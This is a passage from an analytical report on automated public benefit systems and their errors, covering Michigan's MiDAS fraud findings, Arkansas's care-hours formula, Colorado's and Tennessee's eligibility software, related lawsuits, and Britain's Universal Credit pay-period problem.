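The agency's previous form had told people that their employer had supplied evidence against them and that a fraud finding would follow. The new form left this out and introduced the multiple-choice answers, which MiDAS could process more easily than handwriting. The district court found that the new form gave almost no notice of the alleged misconduct or of the consequence of not replying.

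According to Batchelder, a US Department of Labor investigation found that most of the automatic fraud findings came from people who had not replied to the agency. Silence is evidence of dishonesty only if dishonest people are more likely than honest ones to ignore the agency's letter, and the agency had no grounds for thinking they were. Because MiDAS searched back six years, many recipients had long since stopped claiming. It used whatever address it had on file, and thousands of letters came back. Online users received a generic email telling them to check an account they no longer needed. People who telephoned rarely got through. State auditors found that about 90 per cent of more than 260,000 calls in one month of 2014 went unanswered.

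The default finding was also in the specification. The state's tender, quoted in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan), required software that could decide a case "based on existing information" when one or both parties had not answered, and MiDAS did this. Robodebt had treated silence as evidence of what someone earned, which better records could have settled. A finding of fraud also depends on the person's intention, which no wage record contains.

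### Missing and unreadable records

Other findings were wrong because the information was false or missing, even though the rules ran as written. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reprints a 2017 investigation by the Detroit Free Press, which obtained internal records and appeal decisions. These suggest that the agency failed to transfer some data from its 30-year-old mainframe into MiDAS, and corrupted or lost some of it permanently.

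Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, accurately told the agency in August 2013 that he had quit his job, and the agency refused him benefits. MiDAS still produced a fraud finding. In April 2014 a judge blamed a "glitch" in the new system and threw the finding out, after the agency's representative conceded that there had been no fraud.

Paper forms caused similar errors. Nathan Gazza faxed a form to the agency, where it went into a separate archive of scanned documents that MiDAS could not read. MiDAS could therefore treat someone who had answered as if they had not.

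Claimants sometimes benefited from the missing records at first. Gregory Saltzman forgot to register for work, a condition of receiving benefits, but the agency kept paying him for about four months before accusing him of fraud. The judge who overturned the fraud finding pointed out that failing to register does not improve anyone's chance of receiving benefits.

The agency neither confirmed nor denied the transfer problem, and no published figure shows how many findings it caused. The agency later attributed most of its reversals to missing intent or averaged wages. The rules were therefore a larger cause of the reversed findings than the lost records, although those records could also have contained evidence of an honest mistake.

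### What the 93 per cent measures

The best-known figure about MiDAS comes from a review that the agency finished in late 2016. The agency re-examined 22,427 fraud findings and overturned 93 per cent of them, according to FOX 17 (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) puts the number overturned at 20,965 and adds that the US Department of Labor took part. Batchelder credits the state's Auditor General with the review, but the agency's own announcements show that it did the review itself.

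The 93 per cent covers cases that the computer had decided, not everyone MiDAS flagged. A separate figure of 92 per cent, which sometimes appears beside it, concerns appeals. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) traces it to a February 2016 state audit, which found that only 8 per cent of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld.

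The agency then reviewed the rest. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), from the agency's parent body, gives the final results for people who had not appealed:

| How the agency first decided | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

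The first row probably includes the 22,427 cases from 2016. If so, the agency reversed about 74 per cent of the other computer-decided findings, and this lower rate brought the overall rate down from 93 to 85 per cent.

Cases with human involvement were reversed about half as often as fully automated ones, but this difference does not isolate the effect of staff involvement. The agency did not assign cases at random, and those it sent to investigators may have contained better evidence. Staff also worked from the same rules as the automated system and could decide cases with its logic trees, which required a finding of fraud whenever the claimant had not replied.

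The boundary between the two groups is uncertain as well. MiDAS recorded each change in a case's status with either an employee's name or, for changes made by the software, the word "batch". In the file of Kristen Mendyk, another claimant who sued, "batch" appears beside steps that took place within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., but the agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the decisions. In January 2017, the agency said in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) that staff had been involved in all the cases outside its first review. Its final table puts nearly 18,000 more cases in the computer-decided group.

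A person could still owe money after a reversal. Most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud, the Talent Investment Agency reported. The agency's interim report on the cases with staff involvement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives a different main reason, averaged wages, which accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals in that group. The agency overturned findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not. Both accounts can be right, because more than three-quarters of all reversals came from the computer-decided group.

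The 93 per cent is the share of automatic fraud findings that the agency could not sustain on review. The result is still severe, because the penalty of up to four times the benefits depended on the finding of intent.

### Counting the people accused

Reports usually say that MiDAS wrongly accused either 20,000 or 40,000 people. The lower number comes from the first review. Associated Press (2017) reported "at least 20,000 people" shortly after the agency had overturned 20,965 findings. Some people had more than one finding, so the number of findings is higher than the number of people.

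The higher number comes from the agency's announcements in early 2017 that it was reviewing about 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people, before anyone knew how many findings would be upheld. Later accounts, including Carr's and Kohl's in *Automated Stategraft*, describe all 40,000 people as wrongly accused.

The final review covered 62,784 findings. SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* reports that 43,928 were reversed. The Talent Investment Agency counted 49,910 people in the cases from the period, but not how many of them had a finding reversed. If people with reversed findings had as many findings each as everyone else, there would be about 35,000 of them. Another 4,955 findings had gone through appeals, which brings the total to 67,739, one fewer than the number of fraud findings the state reported to the district court.

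### Two years of warnings

Administrative judges were blaming MiDAS for false findings by April 2014, sixteen months before the agency stopped the automatic decisions. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). An appeal could correct one finding but not the rule that produced it. People who had never seen the letters were the least likely to appeal, and claimants who reached a hearing often did not know what they had to disprove. Batchelder writes that the agency's information was unavailable at hearings because nobody could access MiDAS and no paper copies existed.

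Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy group, testified that he had repeatedly advised against the logic trees for fraud. Sharon Moffett-Massey, the director from April 2014, testified that she knew of no problems with the system. She turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often.

In September 2015 a federal official told Moffett-Massey that an automated system may not make a fraud determination. She replied that the agency had found no such limit in the regulations. The Department of Labor formally concluded in November that the practice broke federal law. An April 2016 state audit found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, as FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports. In January 2017 the state moved Moffett-Massey to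 other work.

The agency had a financial interest in the penalties. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. By August 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million.

### Three lawsuits

Zynda v. Arwood was the quickest of the main lawsuits to be resolved. Claimants and the Sugar Law Center, a legal charity, filed it in federal court in April 2015, and the agency settled it in February 2017. According to *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the settlement requires trained staff to review every potential fraud case and the agency to delay collection during appeals. Employers' wage records must also let the agency attribute earnings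 to a particular week. This corrected the averaging of earnings, which a human reviewer working from quarterly totals might have repeated.

Compensation took much longer. Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency, a class action in the state courts, also began in 2015. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* describes two rulings by the Michigan Supreme Court. In 2019 the court limited the class to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded anyone from whom the state had first collected during MiDAS's first seventeen months. In 2022 it held that the claimants could seek damages under the state constitution. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024. About 3,000 people shared it, receiving an average of about $6,700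 each.

Cahoo and others filed the third case in March 2017 against officials and contractors. They argued that the state had denied them due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing before the government takes someone's property. In 2020, the district court refused to let them represent everyone affected, because each person's outcome depended on whether the notices had reached that person. In the Robodebt class action, by contrast, the Australian court could define the unlawful debts by how the government had calculated them.

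In June 2023 the federal appeals court ruled that Moffett-Massey and Geskey had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages claims unless they violated clearly established law. Chief Judge Sutton, writing for the majority in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, agreed that it "does not make sense" to let a program decide questions of intent. But the four remaining claimants had a chance to appeal before they lost any money, which happened months or years after the findings. No precedent clearly made that procedure unlawful, and Sutton wrote that the result would be the same if staff had carried out every step. Batchelder would have let a jury decide whether the two officials were responsible.

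### The contractors' defence

The software company FAST Enterprises built MiDAS. The consultancy CSG Government Solutions helped write the tender and managed the project. Both companies argued that the agency had chosen the rules and made the decisions.

This was partly true. The agency supplied the logic trees that FAST coded, and controlled them throughout. CSG had recommended averaging earnings when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures, and had urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud. The agency adopted the averaging but ignored two safeguards that CSG had also recommended, a clearer questionnaire and a system in which examiners reviewed the computer's proposed decisions.

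In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the district court refused to dismiss the claims against either company, holding that a contractor could share responsibility for foreseeable harm from its work. FAST had also agreed to make the letter templates comply with legal requirements for delivery. FAST argued that no law at the time prohibited automatic decisions, but the court pointed to a Michigan statute that required the agency's designated representatives to examine claims, and found that MiDAS was clearly not one. It also rejected what it called the "just following orders" defence. These rulings allowed the claims to go to trial but did not establish liability. The claims against both companies were still pending in June 2023, more than six years after the case began.

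### What has replaced MiDAS

The agency switched off the automatic fraud findings in 2015 but kept the rest of MiDAS. A state law passed in 2017 prohibits fraud findings based only on discrepancies a computer identified, and the legislature cut the maximum penalty from four times the benefits to the amount of the benefits. Federal guidance from November 2023 bars states from letting automated systems decide claims without human review, according to Kohl.

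These changes did not end every old case. The 2017 review left about 18,900 findings in place. In 2020 the director of a University of Michigan law clinic told state senators that the agency was still pursuing close to 20,000 of the people MiDAS had charged. Kohl, who has represented such claimants, wrote in 2024 that the agency still treated findings as final if the claimant had not appealed within 30 days, even if the claimant had never received the letter.

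In 2023 the state hired the consultancy Deloitte to replace MiDAS. Kohl reports an estimated cost of $78 million, and according to Carr, the agency planned to have the new system running by 2025.

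## Benefit eligibility systems in Arkansas, Colorado and Tennessee

Michigan used software to accuse people of fraud. Most eligibility software does more routine work, and its errors deprive people of help they depend on. Three such systems handled Medicaid, the public health insurance that American states run under federal rules for people on low incomes and many disabled people. In Arkansas, the main fault was in how a formula measured need. In Colorado, programmers wrote rules that had no basis in law. In Tennessee, the software worked from missing or scrambled data and sent misleading letters.

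### Care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays attendants to help disabled people at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses used to judge how many hours of help each person needed. The Arkansas Department of Human Services had used a standard questionnaire, ArPath, since 2013 to decide who qualified for care. In January 2016 it merged two programmes into ARChoices and began to set the hours with a formula, the Resource Utilization Groups method. The programme served about 8,800 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

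A nurse still visited and recorded the answers. The formula used those answers to place the person in a group, and everyone in a group received the same number of hours. The nurse could not add hours for someone whose circumstances the questions missed.

A simplified, invented example shows how a small change in the answers could reduce someone's care by many hours. A nurse scores how much help a person needs with each of four tasks, from 0 (none) to 4 (complete). A total of 12 or more gives the person 40 hours of care a week, a total of 8 to 11 gives 28, and anything lower gives 16.

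```
                      First visit    Second visit
Eating                     3              3
Using the toilet           3              3
Moving in bed              3              3
Getting out of bed         3              2
Total                     12             11
Hours a week              40             28
```

This person loses 12 hours a week because of one point on one question. Someone whose total fell from 16 to 12 would lose nothing, although their score had changed four times as much. A group system changes the hours in jumps, unlike the gradual taper in the Robodebt example, so the effect of an answer depends on how close the person was to a boundary. The formula is deterministic only once the nurse has chosen a score, and two careful nurses could easily disagree over whether someone is a 2 or a 3.

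The real formula used far more items. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in March 2018 that a score of three instead of four on a few of them could reduce a person's care by dozens of hours a month.

Some answers were accurate but misleading. *The Automated Administrative State* reports that the formula reduced an amputee's care because he had "no foot problems", which was literally true because the foot was missing. The designers had presumably included foot problems as a sign that someone needs more help, without considering people missing a foot.

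The lawsuits also exposed ordinary programming mistakes. Lecher reported that a software vendor had installed a version of the formula that did not account for diabetes. An error in coding cerebral palsy also produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly lowering their hours.

In testimony from October 2016 in a federal case, Jacobs v. Gillespie, agency officials admitted they did not know how the system worked. The people who wrote the formula and the software vendors could not or would not explain it either. On cross-examination, the agency and its partners conceded that they had missed the errors the claimants found, and that in many instances they lacked the expertise to find them. The same answers always gave the same hours, and someone with the full rules could have worked through them by hand. But neither the nurse who recorded the answers nor the officials responsible for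 the result knew the rules well enough to tell a recipient why their hours had fallen.

The number of people who lost care is harder to establish. The best-known figure, an average cut of 43 per cent, is what the claimants in a state lawsuit alleged about their own hours. *The Automated Administrative State* says that nearly half of Arkansas's Medicaid recipients were harmed, but the formula applied only to ARChoices, so that share can at most describe people in the programme.

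### The Ledgerwood rulings

Seven recipients brought the state lawsuit in January 2017. They challenged how the department had adopted the formula, and the trial court temporarily barred it from cutting their hours. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld that order, agreeing that the claimants were likely to win and that losing care would do them irreparable harm. It also held that they did not have to exhaust the department's own appeals before going to court. This was important because an appeal about one person's hours would have been poorly suited to challenging a formula that applied to everyone.

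On 14 May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled that the department had not given the public adequate notice before adopting the formula, and barred its use until it was properly adopted. The department proposed an emergency rule, and a legislative committee approved it the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). A week after the first ruling, Griffen again ordered the department to stop, and told its lawyers to explain why the department was not in contempt. The Supreme Court later overturned the contempt order. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department appeared to have evaded the May ruling by "running to the legislature", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

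Griffen ruled on how the department had adopted the formula and did not decide whether the hours it assigned were right, so the department could respond with new paperwork and leave the calculation unchanged. The claimants had won a right to public notice. Notice before 2016 might have helped, because people with amputations or cerebral palsy could have pointed out what the questions missed. In 2018, with the software already in use, an emergency rule satisfied the department's supporters in the legislature within days and gave the public little chance to comment.

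The department also had less freedom than the dispute suggests. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. During the dispute, a federal official told Arkansas that it could not go back to nurses' judgement because the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. There is a reasonable case for that position, because if nurses set the hours, two people with the same needs may get different amounts of care depending on who visits them, and a cautious or generous nurse's decision is hard to challenge. A common formula removes this variation, but it gives the same hours to everyone in a group, including people whose needs differ in ways the questionnaire does not record.

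Kevin De Liban, the legal-aid lawyer who represented the claimants, has since argued for something between the two. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) want agencies first to ask whether an algorithm suits the task, and then to give people real power to modify or suspend it. By that standard, the Arkansas nurses were not overseeing the algorithm, even though they met every recipient. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban concede that research has not yet settled which kinds of oversight work in benefit programmes. In 2020, according to *The Automated Administrative State*, New York was still using the formula that Arkansas had defended in court.

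### Colorado's miscoded rules

The Arkansas formula had at least come from a deliberate decision by the department. Some of the rules in the Colorado Benefits Management System, which decides eligibility for Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits, had not come from any lawmaker or agency head. *The Automated Administrative State*, drawing on Citron's earlier research in *Technological Due Process*, gives three examples:

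- The system ended Medicaid for breast cancer patients on the basis of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised.
- It refused food stamps to people with past drug convictions, in violation of Colorado law.
- It required staff to ask applicants whether they were "beggars", which no law called for.

The breast cancer error amounts to extra conditions in a test:

```
Law     eligible = meets the legal conditions
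Code    eligible = meets the legal conditions
                   AND income below a limit
                   AND assets below a limit
```

The mistake is easy to overlook because the added conditions look normal. Many Medicaid categories have an income limit and some have an asset limit. Tennessee's category for breast and cervical cancer, for example, has an income limit but no asset limit. A programmer who applied the usual tests to every category would write code that seems sensible to anyone without the statute at hand. The program would run without an error message, and its trace for a refused patient would show an income above the limit.

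The system used more than 900 rules that had never been through public rulemaking. Some of them may still have been fair readings of the law and produced correct decisions. The number of people each rule affected would matter more than the number of rules.

Citron argues that programmers make policy when they write such rules into code. American administrative law has separate safeguards for general rules and for individual decisions. Before an agency adopts a general rule, it normally publishes a draft and invites comments. When it decides someone's case, it owes that person notice, reasons and a hearing. A coded income limit works like a general rule because it applies to every patient in the category, but the public sees only individual refusals, so nobody can comment on the limit. The individual safeguards are weak too, because a patient who is refused cannot know that the limit was invented.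 Citron concludes that automated systems combine the two kinds of decision without following the safeguards for either.

Officials made policy informally before benefit systems were automated. Manuals, training courses and office habits also fill gaps in the law, and a clerk who misremembers an asset limit will unlawfully turn people away too. But a lawyer can request a manual and read it, while checking Colorado's code would have required someone who could read both the code and the statute. The limit invented in that code also applied statewide.

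That kind of checking is expensive, and Citron argues that courts are badly placed to order it. Under the test from Mathews v. Eldridge, a 1976 Supreme Court case, a court deciding how much procedure someone is owed weighs the person's interest and the risk of error against the cost of extra safeguards to the government. Let F be the cost of working out what a program does, b the average value of correcting one wrong decision, and N the number of wrong decisions that the same fault causes. A court with one claimant before it tends to compare F with b, when the investigation is worthwhile if

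F < N × b

Suppose that an investigation costs $200,000 and a corrected decision is worth $2,000 to the person. The investigation looks far too expensive for one claimant's case, but if the fault has affected 5,000 people, correcting it is worth $10 million. Citron therefore proposes that officials investigate the quality of such systems rather than leave individual claimants to prove each fault.

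Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 for errors in processing food benefits, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), which does not separate miscoded rules from other mistakes. County staff might go through 80 screens in the state's benefits system for one moderately complex application, copying data by hand between them. Deloitte has maintained the system since 2018 for $30–50 million a year, according to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025).

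Legislation from the Colorado General Assembly now calls for modular replacements built on published, open standards, with the state controlling their direction. This should make it easier to change contractors and correct a faulty component. However, open standards for exchanging data between components do not require the state to publish the eligibility rules inside them, and outsiders would need those rules to compare them with the law.

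### Tennessee's Medicaid system

TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, covers about 1.7 million people. In 2019 it moved them to the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS), which Deloitte designed and built. The most detailed account is the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) in A.M.C. v. Smith, a class action on behalf of people who had lost coverage since March 2019.

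The court accepted that TEDS had advantages. It could gather data from other state and federal agencies and often approve an application overnight, while neither of the two older systems could make automatic decisions. Before the pandemic, TennCare processed about 100,000 annual renewals a month and rechecked another 200,000 cases in which something had changed. Relying on paper was also risky. The National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Federal court* recounts a 2019 newspaper investigation that found at least 220,000 children had lost coverage or were at risk of losing it under a process that relied heavily on mailed forms.

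Medicaid has dozens of eligibility categories, and a person needs to fit only one. If Cᵢ(x) means that person x meets the conditions of category i, then

eligible(x) = C₁(x) or C₂(x) or … or Cₙ(x)

The software can approve someone as soon as it finds one category that fits, but it can lawfully refuse them only after ruling out every category. A program that overlooks a category will therefore refuse people who qualify only through that category, but the omission will never cause it to approve an ineligible person.

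TEDS overlooked categories for disabled people. Anyone who receives Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal payment for poor people who are elderly or disabled, gets TennCare automatically. Some people who lose SSI keep their coverage under special rules. One rule covers "disabled adult children", who became disabled before age 22 and lost SSI because they began receiving Social Security benefits, for example after a parent died or retired. TennCare must ignore those benefits when it calculates their income. Under another rule, the Pickle Amendment, it ignores only the cost-of-living increases since the person's SSI ended.

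When TEDS started, it did not properly load the data fields that identified these groups. Staff had to look for the information in data from other agencies, and they did so inconsistently. Michael Hill belonged in the group of disabled adult children, but the transfer to TEDS in January 2019 put him in the Pickle group. TEDS applied the Pickle rule correctly, but that rule ignored too little of his income, so TEDS found that he was over the limit and began to end his coverage. In a hypothetical case, someone receives $1,300 a month from Social Security, $200 of it from cost-of-living increases, and the limit is $900. The Pickle rule counts $1,100 of that income and the person is refused, although the correct rule would count none of it and the person would qualify.

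Hill's sister appealed in May 2019, and ten days later lawyers wrote to TennCare to explain which category applied. TennCare still stopped his coverage that September. It restored the coverage in October after the lawyers called, but did not admit the original error until April 2020.

The transfer mixed up other people's records. DiJuana Davis's family had the same case number in the old system as an unrelated family, so TennCare merged the two households and sent Davis's letters to the wrong address. When no answer came, TEDS ended coverage for Davis and her five children, and she had to miss an operation that TennCare had already approved. TennCare had no way to identify the households it had mixed up and relied on the people affected to appeal or apply again, though, as in Michigan, they might never have received the letter.

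### Letters that described a review

TEDS also generated the letters telling people their coverage was ending. It assembled them from templates, using if-then rules to select a particular sentence for a particular result. Every such letter said that TennCare had "looked at you for different kinds of coverage" before deciding. The template included this sentence regardless of which categories TEDS had considered. Hill's sister read it and believed that TennCare had already considered the category he belonged to. The court found these statements misleading.

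Until December 2022, TennCare's letters ending coverage cited a 95-page collection of regulations instead of the specific rule behind the decision. More than 179,000 people received one. Kimberly Hagan, the official with the final say over the design of TEDS, admitted that federal law required a specific citation but said TennCare had put other changes to the system first. TennCare (2024) argued in its post-trial brief that the old citation was lawful and that the issue no longer mattered because it had changed the letters. The court found that the old citation was unlawful.

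TennCare could also close an appeal without a hearing if the person did not identify what it considered a valid factual mistake. Carlissa Caudill, who had advanced lung disease, qualified automatically because she received SSI, but TEDS did not recognise this. The questionnaire TennCare sent her did not ask about SSI. When she appealed, TennCare asked her to name its mistake, which was in its own records, where she could not have seen it. It then closed the appeal for lack of facts. She went two months without coverage in 2019 and avoided treatment because she could not pay for it. TennCare later restored her coverage for that period, which could pay old bills but not replace the care she had missed.

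The court held that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. TennCare's director, Stephen Smith, had attributed the errors to inaccurate data, staff mistakes or defects in the system, but the court held the agency responsible because TEDS had ignored information in "TennCare's—if not TEDS—possession". On this view, an agency cannot excuse a wrong refusal by showing that its software never received a fact the agency held elsewhere. The claimants lost on other points, including their allegation that TennCare had no system for accommodating disabled people.

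### After the Tennessee ruling

TennCare had made some repairs by then. Since 2020 it has asked the Social Security Administration to confirm that a person's SSI has ended before relying on that information. But mistakes continued. In May 2023 an employee checked the usual field for Patrick Guyton's disability category, found it empty and did not look elsewhere, so TennCare wrongly told him that his coverage would end. In May and June that year, TennCare twice cancelled and reinstated coverage for Curtis Amos, who is paralysed and needs 11 hours of nursing a day. In August a worker cancelled his coverage again, this time without notice. Staff could correct for the software's gaps, but only if they knew that an empty field did not rule out a disability.

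*Case Explainer* (Grusin and Edwards, 2024), written for the claimants' side, calls the ruling a major victory. The ruling established liability but did not order a remedy, and the claimants had not asked for damages. The court told the two sides to try mediation, with a hearing on remedies if that failed, according to the Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*. In September 2024, five years after Davis's family lost coverage, the court's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* confirmed that the ruling was neither final nor open to appeal.

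*A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) reports that at least 25 states have hired Deloitte to build or run benefit systems. In 2025, Michigan's Medicaid system, which is separate from its unemployment software, wrongly denied benefits to Marie Noon, a disabled woman with a rare inflammatory disease. The lawyer who got the denial overturned blamed an IT error. States are now reprogramming these systems again to comply with new federal legislation.

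### Seventy-one court dockets

These cases are well documented because people sued. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas looked for patterns in 71 federal and state court dockets from lawsuits contesting algorithm-based decisions in disability, unemployment or nutrition programmes. The study found that results depart from the law when flawed data, poor design choices or a system's inherent limits distort the translation of legal requirements into computer logic.

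Davis's merged household is a clear case of flawed data, and Colorado's invented income limit is a design fault. The Arkansas formula could not account for needs that its questions left out, which is probably an inherent limit. Cases often involve more than one source of error. Hill's record was wrong, but the design of TEDS also meant that one missing field determined the outcome. Gules-Guctas argues that such errors are a systemic governance problem, not isolated glitches, and that agencies need legal, organisational and technical oversight together. Similar faults in different states and programmes support this view.

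The dockets are not enough to calculate how often benefit systems make mistakes, because they include neither the number of wrong decisions nor the total number of decisions. A single case may cover seven people, as in Ledgerwood, or everyone who lost coverage in a state over several years, as in A.M.C. v. Smith. Suppose one system makes a million decisions and gets 1 per cent wrong, while another makes 10,000 and gets 10 per cent wrong. If one wrong decision in a thousand leads to a lawsuit, the first system will face ten lawsuits and the second will face one, although the second is ten times as likely to be wrong about any given person.

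People also differ in how likely they are to sue. Gules-Guctas's earlier dissertation, *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), found that claimants tended to see an automated decision as an anomaly because it contradicted their past experience. Going to court then took persistence and usually a constitutional claim about fair procedure. Arkansas recipients could compare their new hours with the ones a nurse had given them. A first-time applicant who receives a plausible refusal has no such comparison, and someone who receives too much has no reason to complain. Lawsuits therefore over-represent sudden losses among existing recipients. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020), an earlier review of such litigation, has the same limitation.

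To estimate an error rate, an agency would have to draw a random sample of all its decisions, including approvals and refusals that nobody appealed, and have people check them against the law and the original evidence. Rerunning the same software would not be enough, because it would repeat errors such as Colorado's invented limits and Tennessee's missing fields. Michigan's review of its fraud findings came closer because it included people who had never appealed, but it did not cover claims that the software had not flagged as fraud.

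## Monthly pay periods in Britain's Universal Credit

Checking a sample of decisions against the law would not reveal harm caused by the law itself. The software for Britain's Universal Credit applied the regulations correctly, yet some working parents lost several hundred pounds a year because of the date they first claimed. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted irrationally by leaving those regulations unchanged. A year later the court rejected a similar complaint about a larger loss.

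### How a payday changes an award

The government calculates Universal Credit separately for each *assessment period*, a month that starts on the same day of the month as the person's first claim. It starts with a maximum amount, which depends on factors such as children and rent, and subtracts part of any earnings. Parents and people whose health limits their work can earn a fixed sum, the *work allowance*, before their payment falls. At the time of these cases, each pound earned above the allowance reduced the payment by 63 pence.

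Employers report each wage payment to the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), which passes the information on. The software counts the wages reported in the period, or nil if there are none. It then adjusts the award without a separate decision about earnings, as the Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) describes.

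Suppose a parent earns £1,000 a month and has an allowance of £300. The parent is paid on the last day of the month, which is also the first day of each assessment period. When that day is a Saturday, the employer pays on Friday, before the new period begins. Two wages then fall in the old period and none in the new one.

| | First period | Second period | Total deducted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wage in each period | 0.63 × (1,000 − 300) = £441 | £441 | £882 |
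| Both wages in the first | 0.63 × (2,000 − 300) = £1,071 | £0 | £1,071 |

The parent loses £189, although the job and the pay are the same. The loss is 63 per cent of the allowance that went unused in the second period. The government cut the taper from 63 to 55 per cent in 2021, which would reduce the loss to £165.

The example holds only for a maximum award of at least £1,071. An award cannot fall below zero, so a parent with a maximum of £800 would receive £718 over two months with one wage in each, but £800 if both wages fell in one period.

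A calendar in the Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) shows how often this happened. In 2018 a worker with these dates had no wage in four of the twelve periods and two wages in three others. A parent who received help with housing costs had an allowance of £192 that year, so losing it four times cost about £484. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady and one of four working mothers who sued, put her loss at about £500 a year.

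The awards also varied widely. Claire Woods, another of the four, received £913.76 for a period with one wage, £64.91 for a period with two and £1,281.19 for a period with none. Her sister, whose periods began on the 15th, did not have this problem. Woods closed her claim to start again on a better date, but under the rules the new claim kept the old dates. She wanted to work for the National Health Service, which paid on the last working day of the month. She took a secretarial job at a livestock auction instead, because it agreed to pay her in the first week.

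### Whether the software had misread the regulations

Regulation 54 of the Universal Credit Regulations 2013 requires the calculation of earned income to be "based on the actual amounts received" in the assessment period. In January 2019 the Divisional Court, part of the High Court, ruled that "based on" allowed the figure to be adjusted when a wage was for another month. On that reading, the software had been misapplying the law.

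The Court of Appeal disagreed, "with some reluctance". Lady Justice Rose noted that the same regulation covers a tradesman paid in one sum after months of work and an employee paid a bonus for half a year's sales. If officials had to match income to when someone earned it, they would have to examine all such payments, and the regulation contained no rule for when to adjust. Rose also had a more ordinary explanation for the words "based on", that other regulations remove items such as certain expenses from the total. The drafters had wanted a computer to be able to calculate awards, and she treated that aim as a legitimate guide to the regulation's meaning.

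In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, the legal scholar Jed Meers attributes the double counting to the design of the computer system. On Rose's reading, the regulations were also at fault, because their drafters wrote them with automatic calculation in mind. If the regulations were the specification, a proof that the software met them would have been valid, but the mothers would still have lost the same money.

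### The cost of changing the software

The mothers won on their other argument, that it was irrational to leave the regulations without an exception for them. A decision is irrational in this legal sense if no reasonable authority could have made it, which is very hard to show. The department's lawyer accepted that the effect was arbitrary and that no policy required it, but argued that a remedy would be worse, mainly because it would disrupt an automated system.

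By September 2018 the system had cost £1.3 billion, and the department expected to spend another £1 billion to finish it. Neil Couling, the official responsible for the programme, said that letting assessment periods change would require a complete rebuild costing many hundreds of millions of pounds. Debbie McMahon, the head of service design, put the minimum cost at about £7.35 million. Staff could instead correct awards by hand, but each correction would take an hour and a half.

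The two estimates support opposite conclusions. The court heard that the problem might affect 85,000 claimants. For that many people, £7.35 million is about £86 each, less than the £121 that a parent like Johnson lost in 2018 each time she missed a single allowance. A £300 million rebuild would cost about £3,500 each, or roughly seven years of Johnson's losses.

Rose did not choose between the figures, because she did not accept that such a large change was necessary. Weekends and bank holidays are known years in advance, so a program could check whether someone's payday coincided with the end of their assessment period and, if two similar wages arrived, move the second into the next period. The department had already amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". In 2012, when a minister worried that people might manipulate the timing of their pay, officials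 had replied that they were working on thresholds to flag unusual changes in earnings. Rose found no evidence that the minister had been told about early paydays and had decided to do nothing about them.

She concluded that no reasonable minister would have refused to solve the problem. The problem was predictable, recurred for as long as the person claimed, and affected very many people who could do little to avoid it. It also undermined the purpose of the benefit, which was to make work pay. Several of the mothers said their finances would be steadier if they had no job.

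### The new regulation

*The Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* took effect on 16 November 2020. If someone is paid monthly and two payments from the same job fall in one period, the government "may" count one of them in a different period. In the example above, doing so restores the two deductions of £441.

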